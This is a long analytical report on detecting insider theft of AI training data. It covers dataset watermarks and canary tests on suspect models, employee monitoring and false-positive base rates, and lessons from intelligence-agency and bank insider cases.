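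*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run a rank test on data that nobody marked. Many datasets already contain random strings, such as shortened web addresses and the checksums that programmers use to identify files. A tester can generate more strings in the same way and check whether the model assigns higher probability to the real ones.

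With 100 real strings and 127 generated alternatives for each, the test gave p-values of 0.0031 or less for all 31 combinations of model and training data, and no false positives in seven checks on unseen data. The test requires the model's token probabilities. The generated strings must also have exactly the same format as the real ones, because even a difference in capitalization can produce false positives. For maths problems, Rossi and colleagues replaced the numbers instead, which also worked. Sample numbers or measurements in a lab's dataset might work too if they are random.

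*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes controlling a different error, the share of records flagged as training data that were not used in training. This is useful if a company wants to show that a large part of its dataset was used and can tolerate a few mistakes.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran loss-based tests and their watermark test on the same training runs, and the results help explain the disagreement. In one of the hardest fine-tuning settings, a simple loss test had an AUC of 0.98, while the watermark test had 0.57. But the loss-based tests had the advantage of known clean data or a pool of reference models. So training does leave a signal in unmarked data, but it is hard for an outsider to show how strong a signal a model would give if it hadn't been trained on that data. A watermark solves that problem, but its signal is weaker.

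**Verbatim recall.** If a model is given the opening words of a stolen example and reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly, the company hardly needs a statistical test. Zhang, Das and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of equally plausible continuations. Even if only two tokens were plausible at each step, there would be 2^50, or about 10^15, possible continuations. After 1,000 prompts, a model not trained on the example would have about a one in a trillion chance of producing the right one.

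Verbatim recall of a passage is good evidence that a model was trained on stolen data only if the passage is long, unpredictable, and absent from every public source. The test needs only the model's answers, and a judge can understand the result without statistics. But models reproduce only some of what they train on, so failure to reproduce a passage is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract an example and how well membership inference worked on it, so it makes sense to try both methods.

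### Testing every recipient's key

A dataset watermark can also help show whose copy a model trained on. The company gives each of 200 recipients a copy watermarked with a different key, much as it gives them different codes in a recipient fingerprint. If a rival's model shows a trace of only one key, the data probably came from the copy marked with that key.

The company has to run 200 tests, and each is another chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent and the cut-off for each is 0.01, the chance that a model that never saw any copy matches at least one key is:

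1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

To keep the overall error rate at 1%, the company divides it by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction:

0.01 ÷ 200 = 0.00005

This works even if the tests are not independent. If the company also tests ten rival models, the cut-off for each key falls to 0.000005.

Current methods often fail to meet the cut-off of 0.00005. To meet it, a single canary would have to rank first among at least 20,000 candidates. Five of Huang and colleagues' 12 median p-values for undiluted data are low enough, but none of those for diluted data are. Ten of TRACE's 12 meet the cut-off easily if its formula is reliable for such extreme values, but its results on clean models give reason to doubt that it is.

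Warm keys are also a bigger danger with 200 recipients, since a few people may well have one. If an innocent researcher's key scores high on many models, the company could keep finding apparent evidence against that researcher. It should therefore test all 200 keys on several clean models before handing out any copies, and replace any keys that score high.

No published work appears to show that this works for language models with many copies of one dataset. TRACE comes close, in that Zhang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a medical dataset and a maths dataset marked with different keys. Each key gave overwhelming evidence for its own dataset and none for the other. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used up to 16 keys in one model. In both experiments each key marked different documents, whereas 200 copies of one dataset would have nearly the same content. A thief could also combine several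 people's copies, which would leave less text to reveal each key.

Some indirect evidence comes from marks that developers build into a model so that its output carries them. *MarkTune* (2025) tested one marked model's output with ten wrong keys, and each gave false positives at about the expected rate of 1%. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) trained a single model with four keys. All four were detectable, but the signal weakened as keys were added. With four keys, the test caught only half of the marked output on average, at a false positive rate of 1%.

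### When the tests cannot help

Some insiders can copy the unmarked master dataset that training jobs read. If one does, the company has to rely on the tests for unmarked data, and it cannot tell from the model whose access the thief used.

Rewording weakens every method that depends on exact words, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that no strong watermark can survive unlimited rewriting. Made-up facts may survive more rewording. If a rival's staff only read the examples for inspiration and write their own, the rival still gains from the theft, but its model may contain nothing a test could find.

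Some of the most valuable stolen material may never be used as training text. A rival could use a stolen grading rubric only to score its model's answers, in which case a mark in the rubric's wording would have no direct way into the model. Mixture proportions and filtering rules are not training text either.

The tests also require access to the model. TRACE, word pairs and verbatim recall need only the model's answers, so they remain possible if a rival's public model does not give token probabilities. But no test works on a model that the company cannot query, and a rival may never release the model it trained on the stolen data. Whether a court would order the rival to allow tests is a separate legal question.

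A negative result does not clear the rival, because the data may have been too diluted to detect. A positive result shows that the model was trained on the data or on text derived from it, but not that the rival knew. If someone posted the stolen dataset on a public website, the rival's web crawler could have collected it.

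## What can monitoring detect, and how many innocent people does it flag?

Fingerprints and model tests help only once a company has a leaked copy or a suspect model to examine. To find misuse earlier, companies can monitor their staff using access logs, scans of outgoing data, behaviour analytics, decoy records and, more recently, language models that analyse the output of all the other tools. Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people.

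### Access logs

An access log records which account opened which file, and when. Nobody reads most of the log, so a company writes rules that trigger alerts for certain entries, such as someone outside the virus project opening its reference answers. Security analysts review these alerts, but the rules catch only behavior that someone anticipated.

Google therefore also looks for access that doesn't fit the person. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that has run at the company since 2018. It ignores a file's contents and looks at who has opened it before. It represents each employee by the people they work with, based on shared meetings, code reviews, managers and cost centres. If a file's usual readers have little to do with the employee's colleagues, the access gets a high suspicion score. Google had too few examples of real theft to train on, so it trained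 the system on a year of ordinary accesses and on false ones made by pairing an employee with a file that somebody else had opened.

Within weeks of its launch, Facade uncovered several malicious events that nobody had suspected. In a more careful test, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for secrets outside their own area, including unpublished AI research. Analysts checking the ten highest-ranked people each day would have found three or four of the 15, assuming they recognised every attacker they checked.

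Checking ten people a day at a company with more than 100,000 employees keeps the daily false positive rate below 0.01%, but analysts still check 140 people over two weeks. If there were one thief instead of 15, the analysts would have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding the thief in that time, and everyone else they checked would be innocent.

The exercise also suited Facade, because the volunteers went outside their normal work. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade cannot detect employees who misuse files relevant to their own jobs, and that Google relies on other defences for this. Facade was already running when Ding copied the files, and his job gave him access to confidential information of that kind. A researcher who reads the 20,000 virus examples every day and plans to sell them would look in the access log much like an honest colleague.

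### Content scanning at exits

A content scanner inspects data leaving the organization, for example in emails, uploads and files copied to a USB drive. It looks for classification labels, patterns such as account numbers, or passages that match a stored list of protected text. When it finds a match, it can block the transfer, require the sender to give a reason, or alert an analyst.

The company has to decide how much matching text should trigger an alert. If a single sentence from the virus dataset is enough, the scanner will flag every biologist who quotes an example in a question to a colleague. If only long passages count, it may miss a one-page rubric. Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. If 5,000 people each send 40 messages or files a day and the scanner wrongly flags one in 1,000, analysts get 200 false alerts a day.

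A scanner can check only data that passes through it in a form it can read. It cannot detect someone photographing a screen or memorising a rubric, and it may find nothing to match if someone thoroughly rewords the text. Public measurements of scanner accuracy seem to be rare.

### Behaviour analytics

Behaviour analytics uses records of logins, downloads, emails and working hours to score how unusual each person's day is. Analysts review the highest-scoring days. This can catch someone who suddenly downloads far more than usual. It tends to miss slow copying that stays within the normal range, and it may not detect misuse that began before the software established what was normal for that person.

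A high score can have several causes, as Angdembay (2026) explains in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* The worker may be acting out of character, or may simply be unlike the staff whose records trained the detector. Some details in a day's record are also hard to predict for anyone. An alert is therefore not evidence of misconduct, since someone who has just changed teams or is working nights before a deadline also looks unusual.

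Angdembay tested detectors on simulated workplace logs and found that the scores partly reflected who the worker was. One detector scored each day's whole record, including job details and personality scores. It ranked an insider's day of misuse above one of the same person's normal days 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Counting only the part of the score that came from behaviour raised this to 85%. When Angdembay attached another person's profile to the same day's activity, the score went up.

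A company can reduce this problem by comparing each person's activity with their own past activity and by checking who gets flagged. Google says it checks that Facade's alerts do not fall disproportionately on certain categories of employees.

### Decoy records

A decoy might be a folder that appears to hold the finished answers for a secret project that doesn't exist. Opening it alerts an analyst. Decoys have a low false positive rate because nobody needs them for work, but backup software and search tools open files automatically, and people click on things out of curiosity. If each of 5,000 employees opened a decoy by accident once a year, analysts would get about 20 false alerts every working day. Decoys therefore work best in places employees seldom need to go for work.

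Shabtai and colleagues tested decoys against insiders in *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens*. Students played bankers who earned a commission for approving loans and a larger one for misusing the bank's data by referring the customer to a private lender. According to *WiP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper on deception, making 20% of the loan requests fake was enough to detect every loan the students referred to a private lender.

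When a fifth of the requests are fake, a dishonest banker who picks ten at random has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of picking at least one fake. An AI lab could hardly make a fifth of its training data fake. If it put ten decoys among the 20,000 virus examples, someone who opened 200 at random would have about a 10% chance of opening at least one decoy. Opening a decoy would also be little evidence of misuse if that person's job was to read the examples.

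Decoys are better at catching people who go looking for data than people who take what they already use. A hacker has to explore an unfamiliar network, but an employee often knows where the valuable files are, and an administrator may know which ones are fake. This limits what insider-risk teams can learn from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has been testing decoys mainly against outside hackers. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results so far, along with a warning about a false sense of security. The centre wants to deploy two million decoy items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

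### Review by language models

A language model can read logs and messages together and suggest whom to investigate. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 days of records from a simulated company with three insiders. Each model first chose people to investigate and then gave a verdict on each, citing evidence.

All ten models identified the two insiders who acted deliberately, but they differed in how many innocent people they flagged. In records from before the misuse began, most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees (about 2%), while Llama 3.3 flagged 39 (81%). Even at a 2% rate, a model would flag about 100 innocent people in a company of 5,000.

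The third insider was merely careless and had left a password in some notes on code. The main test missed him because it flagged people only after two warning signs. Flynt recommends a separate check for mistakes like this one, which are serious enough to act on after a single event.

In the most worrying result, eight of the ten models judged an insider's colleague suspicious after his account was hijacked. The insider had phoned him, and 17 minutes later somebody logged in to his account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the login, but only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him, because he had been working normally on his own devices the same day. A wrong verdict like this could do more harm than an ordinary false alert, because it comes with a written explanation that sounds convincing.

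Three insiders in one simulated company are too few to give precise error rates, and newer models may do better. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) used logs in which 1% of messages showed signs of an insider. Claude Sonnet 3.7 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o, but it had written the logs, which may have given it an advantage.

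A model that reads everyone's messages is also a security risk. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2026), a US national laboratory report on nuclear facilities, warns that AI monitoring gives attackers more to attack and can be misused. An insider who controlled such a system could use it to find the most valuable files. The model can also only detect what is recorded, and memorising a rubric or photographing a screen may leave no record.

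### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 staff are misusing data, and a test catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. On average, it flags 4.5 misusers and about 50 innocent people, so about 8% of the people it flags are misusers.

The company can then give everyone flagged a second test, with the same catch rate and a 5% false positive rate. If the two tests are independent, meaning that an error on one makes an error on the other no more likely, the result is much better:

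Misusers flagged twice: 4.5 × 0.90 = 4.05

Innocent people flagged twice: 50 × 0.05 = 2.5

Share of flags that are right: 4.05 ÷ 6.55 ≈ 62%

The price is that the company now misses about one misuser in five instead of one in ten.

Real signals are rarely independent, because one innocent cause can set off several of them. A researcher rushing to meet a deadline may work at night, download a large dataset and log in from a new laptop. If the second test wrongly flags half of the innocent people the first one flagged, instead of 5%, about 25 innocent people are still flagged and only 14% of the flags are right. Several tests can also miss the same thief, since someone who takes only files they use for work looks normal to every test based on the same logs. Asking a manager whether a project needed the files would probably help more than another score computed from those logs.

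Human reviewers can also lose their independence. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) notes that examiners who see earlier examiners' results will agree more often but will probably be less accurate. An analyst who knows that the software ranked someone first may likewise be influenced by the ranking and judge less accurately.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the use of polygraphs to screen staff at nuclear weapons laboratories. It calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, took a test more accurate than it thought a polygraph could be. The table compares its results with those for the company above.

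| Test | People tested | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitoring test | 5,000 | 4.5 of 5 | 50 | 8% |
| Two independent tests | 5,000 | 4.05 of 5 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Two overlapping tests | 5,000 | 4.05 of 5 | 25 | 14% |
| Polygraph, set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, set to flag few people | 10,000 | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

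The stricter setting flags almost none of the innocent people but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing the test lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. The Council concluded that polygraph screening forced an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It advised agencies that used the screening anyway to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

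The base rate matters more than the accuracy of the test. In another of the Council's examples, a polygraph catches half of the guilty. If half of the people tested are guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal investigation, 81% of the people it flags are guilty. If one in 1,000 is guilty, 0.4% of the people it flags are.

A false positive rate also means little unless we know how often the test runs. If it runs once a year, it flags about 50 innocent people. If it runs every month and its errors are random, it flags about 570 different innocent people over the year. If it runs every working day, it produces about 50 false alerts a day. Analysts who see so many may start to dismiss them, much as staff at the French bank Société Générale failed to follow up warnings about a rogue trader.

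### How researchers test detectors

Most published detectors have never been tested on a real workforce. Companies rarely release their staff's activity logs, so researchers mostly use a synthetic dataset from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University, which simulates logins, emails, web browsing and file use. One version covers 1,000 simulated employees over more than 500 days, including 70 malicious insiders, according to *Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021).

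That makes the base rate 7%, 70 times the rate in the company of 5,000. The test whose flags were right 8% of the time in that company would flag 63 insiders and about nine innocent people in the CERT data, so 87% of its flags would be right.

The simulated staff are also too predictable. CERT's designers generated normal behaviour by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues say that real employees are far more varied, so a detector tested on CERT may produce many more false positives in a real company. The misuse is scripted. A newer version of CERT has five scenarios, according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), including one in which an employee copies data to a thumb drive before leaving the company. A detector can learn to recognise these scenarios without learning to recognise theft in general.

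In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) had language models play the staff of three 20-person organisations for a month, doing ordinary work and carrying out 15 kinds of attack. They then compared existing detectors on this new data and on CERT by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of misuse caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The average was 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on the new data, and detectors did much worse when tested on data that differed from their training data. The new data is also simulated, so 0.83 may still be too optimistic for a real company.

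Scores on CERT vary a good deal. The best F1 score Flynt knows of on the five-scenario version is 0.89, well below the average that Yu and colleagues report. A detector can also do well under the standard scoring method by ranking people, even if it can't tell which of a suspect's days to investigate. In Angdembay's data, more than 99% of the method's comparisons between a day of misuse and a normal day involved two different people.

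*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that requiring several kinds of evidence cut false alerts from about 80 a day to about 6 on the version of CERT with 1,000 employees. Over 500 days, that would still be about 3,200 false alerts, compared with 70 insiders. Another method it compared produced fewer than one false alert every two days but detected almost no insiders. The paper wrongly describes CERT as data from a real company, and presents the results as evidence that the method works outside its own simulation.

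### OpenAI's search for leakers

Monitoring is more useful when the company already knows something has leaked. In February 2026 The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of news stories.

When a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the company's security team gives the text to a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The tool finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and no confirmed identification appears to be public.

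A list of people with access doesn't show who leaked a file. Many of them may never have opened it, and the list can be enormous, as Ding's lawyers said it was for many of the files he copied. The source may not even be on the list if they heard the information in a meeting or saw it on a colleague's screen, and a journalist may have pieced the story together from several people. A recipient fingerprint is stronger evidence because it identifies one copy, but finding it requires the leaked text, which a news story may only paraphrase.

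Comparing several stories can shorten the list, but less than one might expect. Colleagues on the same project can open mostly the same files, so the same 60 people may have had access to the material behind three stories about that project. If the stories come from unrelated projects, the few people with access to all of them will mostly be administrators and senior managers, whether or not they leaked anything.

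The list is still a useful starting point. If the source is one of 60 people who opened a document, a test's flags are far more likely to be right when it is run on those 60 than on all 5,000 staff. But if the source only heard about the document from one of the 60, nobody on the list talked to the journalist, so anyone the test flags is the wrong person.

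## What do insider cases in intelligence agencies show?

Intelligence agencies investigate people's backgrounds before trusting them with secrets, keep their most sensitive files on isolated networks, and can expect courts to jail staff who leak. AI companies have weaker versions of these protections or none. The agencies still lose data, and official inquiries into several of the worst losses explain what went wrong in more detail than any AI company has published.

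### Robert Hanssen and the unread logs

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly against Soviet intelligence, spied for it and its Russian successors on and off from 1979 to 2001. He gave away the identities of dozens of human sources and thousands of pages of secrets. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the FBI trusted its employees to stay loyal. In 25 years, it reinvestigated Hanssen's background once and never asked him to disclose his finances or take a polygraph. Senior managers had rejected random polygraphs largely because of false positives, a reasonable worry given the National Research Council's later calculations.

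The FBI's failure to review its search logs is harder to excuse. Its case system recorded every search, but nobody checked the records unless someone had already made an allegation. Hanssen ran thousands of improper searches, including many for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The inspector general concluded that an audit would have identified him as someone to investigate. A rule that flags people who repeatedly look themselves up in secret investigation files would take little effort to run, and it would probably raise fewer false alarms than a general score for unusual behaviour.

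Poor records also hurt an innocent man. After the Soviet Union arrested two of the FBI's best sources, a task force could not work out which FBI employees had known about the sources, so it investigated none of those employees. In the 1990s, investigators settled on a CIA officer. The FBI sent prosecutors a 70-page report that presented him as a major spy, although several senior managers doubted that he was one. The FBI cleared him only after receiving information in late 2000 that identified Hanssen.

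Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. People who have been caught may be unreliable about their own motives, but he did break off contact in 1991, around the time a new hunt for spies began. The Soviet Union was also collapsing then, so the hunt may not have been the reason.

Auditors who returned six years after the arrest found that the FBI had made its systems more secure but had not finished fixing them, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007).

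### Snowden, Vault 7 and the reforms of 2011

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of government files to WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which required every agency that uses classified computer networks to set up an insider-threat programme. Under minimum standards issued in 2012, agencies had to monitor what people did on classified networks, combine security, personnel and computer records, and train staff to report concerns.

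Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii with administrator rights, was copying files from the National Security Agency (NSA) while agencies were still setting up these programmes. The Department of Defense Inspector General says he took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. That figure is not a count of the documents he gave to journalists.

The NSA drew up 40 reforms and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. A year later the inspector general checked seven that dealt with administrators and other privileged users. Two worked, two were partly in place and three were not effective. The auditors had picked the seven because they mattered most to security, so the results may not hold for the other 33.

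One of the three failures was a plan to reduce the number of privileged users. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many it had. Afterwards it revoked some users' privileges and made them reapply. It reported the result as a reduction, but it could not document the original number, and the number of privileged users then kept rising. Much the same happened with staff allowed to move data on removable media. An AI company that says it has cut access to a dataset should therefore be able to show how many people had access before and after, counted in the same way.

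The NSA replied that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that no set of measures could remove the risk entirely. The auditors accepted both points but said the agency should still have had a plan and a way to measure progress. They had also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

Other agencies made uneven progress too. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed six parts of the Defense Department. All six had begun programmes that followed the minimum standards, but only three had worked out what normal activity on their networks looked like, which they needed to know to spot abnormal activity.

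The CIA's worst data loss came in spring 2016, more than four years after the executive order, when an employee copied hacking tools from a network that the agency's programmers used. WikiLeaks began publishing material about the tools in March 2017 under the name "Vault 7". The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that users shared administrator passwords and could read old data indefinitely, that most of the sensitive tools were open to everyone on the network, and that the agency had no effective controls on removable media.

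The CIA also did not monitor users on the network, so it could not tell how much it had lost. The estimate ranges from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. The agency did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it a year later. The task force admitted that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead, the CIA might still not have known.

All of this complied with the agency's rules at the time. The CIA had protected its main office network much better, but it let specialist teams run their own systems and largely police themselves. The task force blamed a culture that "prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". An AI lab could easily make the same mistake by monitoring email and laptops closely while letting its researchers run their own clusters and storage.

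The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools, partly because the site had published older versions that were harder to use. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network and took up several terabytes. If the task force was right, tighter access and the folder's size made a difference even against a thief who was already inside the network. A lab can copy the tighter access, but grading rubrics are too small for their size to protect them.

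In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. The public can read parts of the task force's report only because the case went to court, according to Sen. Ron Wyden's office (*Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*).

New cases still involve technical staff. In November 2026, Abraham Lemma, an IT contractor, pleaded guilty to conspiring to spy for Ethiopia. He had used administrator access to remove secrets from a secure building, and the conspiracy ran from 2021 until August 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026).

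Nathan Laatsch, who pleaded guilty in August 2026 to passing secrets to a foreign government, was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. The FBI began investigating him after he sent an email offering classified information, according to *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (Cullum, 2026). The people who run a monitoring system also need to be monitored, preferably by someone outside their team.

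### From a leaked document to a name

Agencies have been much better at tracing leaks than at preventing them. Reality Winner, a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, printed a top-secret report on 9 May 2017 and mailed it to a news outlet. On 30 May the outlet contacted the agency about the story and gave it a copy. Creases in the pages suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out.

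According to Garrick (2017), in *Application for a Search Warrant*, the agency's records showed that six people had printed the report. A check of their work computers showed that only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet. According to Garrick (2017), in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, the FBI heard about the leak on 1 June and questioned her on 3 June, and she admitted it.

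The emails had nothing to do with the leak. Winner had apparently asked for the transcript of a podcast in March, more than a month before the report existed. They pointed to the right person because the print records had already cut the list to six. Suppose one employee in 100 has innocently emailed the outlet at some point. Among the five innocent people on the list, the chance that at least one has done so is:

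1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%

Among 5,000 employees, the same check would flag about 50 innocent people. The investigators also had better evidence than the emails, because Winner had searched for and printed the report, which had nothing to do with her job. An AI lab could log every print and export of its most sensitive rubrics at little expense.

A recent case shows how a leaked copy can accidentally carry a fingerprint. Johnson's (2026) *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* alleges that Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor and system administrator, took a screenshot of an intelligence report, cropped it so that one of four bullet points was illegible, and printed it. Three days later, The Washington Post quoted the other three bullet points.

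By itself this is weak evidence, since a journalist who left out one point at random would pick the same one a quarter of the time. The affidavit also contains stronger evidence. The newspaper published information from five reports, each time within six days of his opening or printing the report. A count of how many other people had opened all five would make this evidence stronger. Investigators also allege that he copied information from his screen onto a notepad and left with the page. The allegation is based on an eyewitness account, and a file log would have shown only that he had the report open.

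Investigators can trace a leak quickly but still be too late to keep the documents from becoming public. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, leaked top-secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, which appeared on social media in October 2024. Harici's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to three years for leaking Israel’s military plans* reports that investigators traced the download of two documents to his post at the US embassy in Cambodia. The FBI arrested him in November 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison in June 2025, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison* (2025).

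Prosecutors said his leaks had gone on for months. The Intercept (2025) reports that it is still not public how many other documents he passed on, or to whom. The agency's download records were enough to find him once the government knew which documents to look up, but they apparently did not trigger an alarm earlier.

### Warning signs and studies of known spies

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old IT worker in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared top-secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with an online chat group. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), the Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit knew he was looking up intelligence he did not need and failed to act properly. There was no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks.

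Some colleagues had seen as many as four incidents. A few held back details because they feared security officials would overreact. The inspector general thought a full report from any one of them would probably have ended the leaks several months earlier.

The Guard disciplined 15 people, removed the wing's commander and took the intelligence group off its mission, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). These penalties may persuade others to report what they see, but may also persuade people who have already kept quiet to stay silent. If colleagues stay silent because they expect an overreaction, a lab could promise that a first report leads only to a discreet check of the access logs.

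Hanssen's colleagues also saw warning signs. They knew he talked about secret sources to people who had no reason to know about them, and some informally tried to limit what he saw. In 1990 his brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, but the supervisor did not pursue it. When technicians later found password-breaking software on his computer, Hanssen said he had needed it to connect a printer. None of his security violations went into his personnel or security file, so nobody could see them together.

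Researchers at PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, have collected cases for decades. They used news reports, court records and other public sources to build a database of Americans who had spied since 1947. It includes people convicted in court and, where the evidence was clear, some who defected or died before trial. Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for the centre covers 209 people.

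An earlier edition, from 2002, covered 150 spies and found that about a quarter had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death in the family, in the months before they began spying. But the database contains only known spies. Without records of similar employees who did not spy, nobody can tell whether a crisis is a warning sign or a common part of life.

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies, and a quarter of the spies have had a recent crisis.

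| Share of all employees with a recent crisis | Employees with a crisis | Spies among them | Chance that one of them is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,500 | 2.5 | 0.1%, the same as for anyone else |
| 5% | 500 | 2.5 | 0.5% |

Even in the second row, 199 out of every 200 people with a crisis are innocent. A proper comparison group would be people with similar jobs, ages and access, whose lives researchers would have to examine as closely as the spies' lives. This is difficult because investigators look into a spy's marriage and bank account only after they suspect something.

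The database can't supply a base rate for AI companies either, because it leaves out spies who were never caught and nearly all of the more ordinary misuse, such as taking files to a new job. It includes an average of about three known spies a year, and in 2015 more than four million people were eligible for access to classified information. That is less than one known spy per million people a year, hundreds of times lower than the earlier example of 1 in 2,000.

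In 2015, Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers arranged the warning signs into a sequence in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. In their "critical path", a person starts with some vulnerability, such as a history of breaking rules or trouble getting on with people. Personal, financial or work stress follows, and then behaviour that worries colleagues. The organisation then ignores this behaviour or handles it badly. The risk of a serious act rises with each step.

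The model is based on research into insiders who had already done harm, so it has the same gap as PERSEREC's data. It shows a path that many offenders took, but not how many other people followed it and did nothing wrong. The categories are also broad enough to fit almost anyone in hindsight. Hanssen had low self-esteem, money trouble before his last period of spying, and a long record of security violations that the FBI mishandled. Yet he did not drink heavily, gamble or spend ostentatiously, and his family life looked stable to colleagues.

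The model is more useful as advice to employers than as a way to pick out suspects. An employer can do little about an employee's childhood or divorce, but it can record security violations in one place and respond to them early and fairly. This is worth doing even if the employee would never have stolen anything.

### What carries over to an AI company

The table shows how seven of these losses came to light.

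| Case | Time from first leak or theft to discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | About 21 years | The FBI received information that identified him |
| Snowden | Up to 10 months | Newspapers published documents |
| Vault 7 | About a year | WikiLeaks announced that it had the files |
| Winner | Three weeks | A news outlet contacted the agency |
| Teixeira | More than a year | Documents spread online |
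| Rahman | Months | Documents appeared on social media |
| Lemma | About two years | Reportedly, an internal security review |

In five of the seven cases, the agency learned of the loss because somebody published the material or was about to. Monitoring may work more often than this suggests, since agencies have little reason to publicise thefts that they stop early. A rival that buys a stolen dataset will keep quiet about it, so an AI company is more likely than an agency to face what the CIA's task force feared, a thief who never publishes. The company would have to look for the loss by reviewing old logs and testing rivals' models for canaries and watermarks.

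A company also has fewer ways to follow up. The FBI could search Winner's home and car, whereas xAI depended on Li's cooperation. A company can't rely on security clearances to make up for this, because most of the people in these cases had them. Background checks at hiring may keep out some risky candidates, but Hanssen's found nothing to suggest that he would spy, and he began three years after he joined the FBI.

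Many of the agencies' mistakes were basic, and a lab can avoid them without an agency's powers. It can give each administrator a separate account, keep a current list of who has privileged access, and have someone outside the team read the logs. Dividing information into compartments is harder for a lab to adopt, because researchers have good reasons to share. The agencies had loosened their own compartments partly because the 9/11 Commission criticised them for not sharing information.

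## What do insider cases in banks and trading firms show?

Banks and trading firms also trust thousands of people with things worth stealing, but they have two advantages over an AI company. Their accounts have to balance, so stolen money leaves a discrepancy that somebody may notice. They also answer to regulators, who can fine them and publish what went wrong. Copying a dataset leaves no such discrepancy, so the most useful cases for an AI company are those where staff took information rather than money.

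### Fraud cases from the Secret Service's files

Most of the systematic evidence is about money, though. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 fraud cases, mostly at financial firms, from the files of the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. Insiders were involved in 67 of the cases, and nearly all of those ended in a conviction. The study came from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group that also made the simulated logs widely used to test detectors.

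The study's best-known figure is the average delay between the start of the theft and its discovery, which was almost 32 months in the 47 insider cases with complete dates. Those insiders had worked at the firm for an average of more than five years before they started stealing, so a background check at hiring would usually have come years too early. The study's figures for a wider set of 61 cases, including some outsiders, imply an average delay of about 25 months.

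Most of these insiders did not need technical skill. In 57 of the 80 cases, the thief used ordinary access or a non-technical way around a rule, and only six thieves are known to have had technical jobs. By contrast, many of the intelligence agencies' worst losses involved system administrators. This is probably because insiders at banks stole money, which an accountant can move, while those at agencies stole files, which an administrator can copy. An AI company is more like an agency than a bank in this respect, because its training data is also stored in files.

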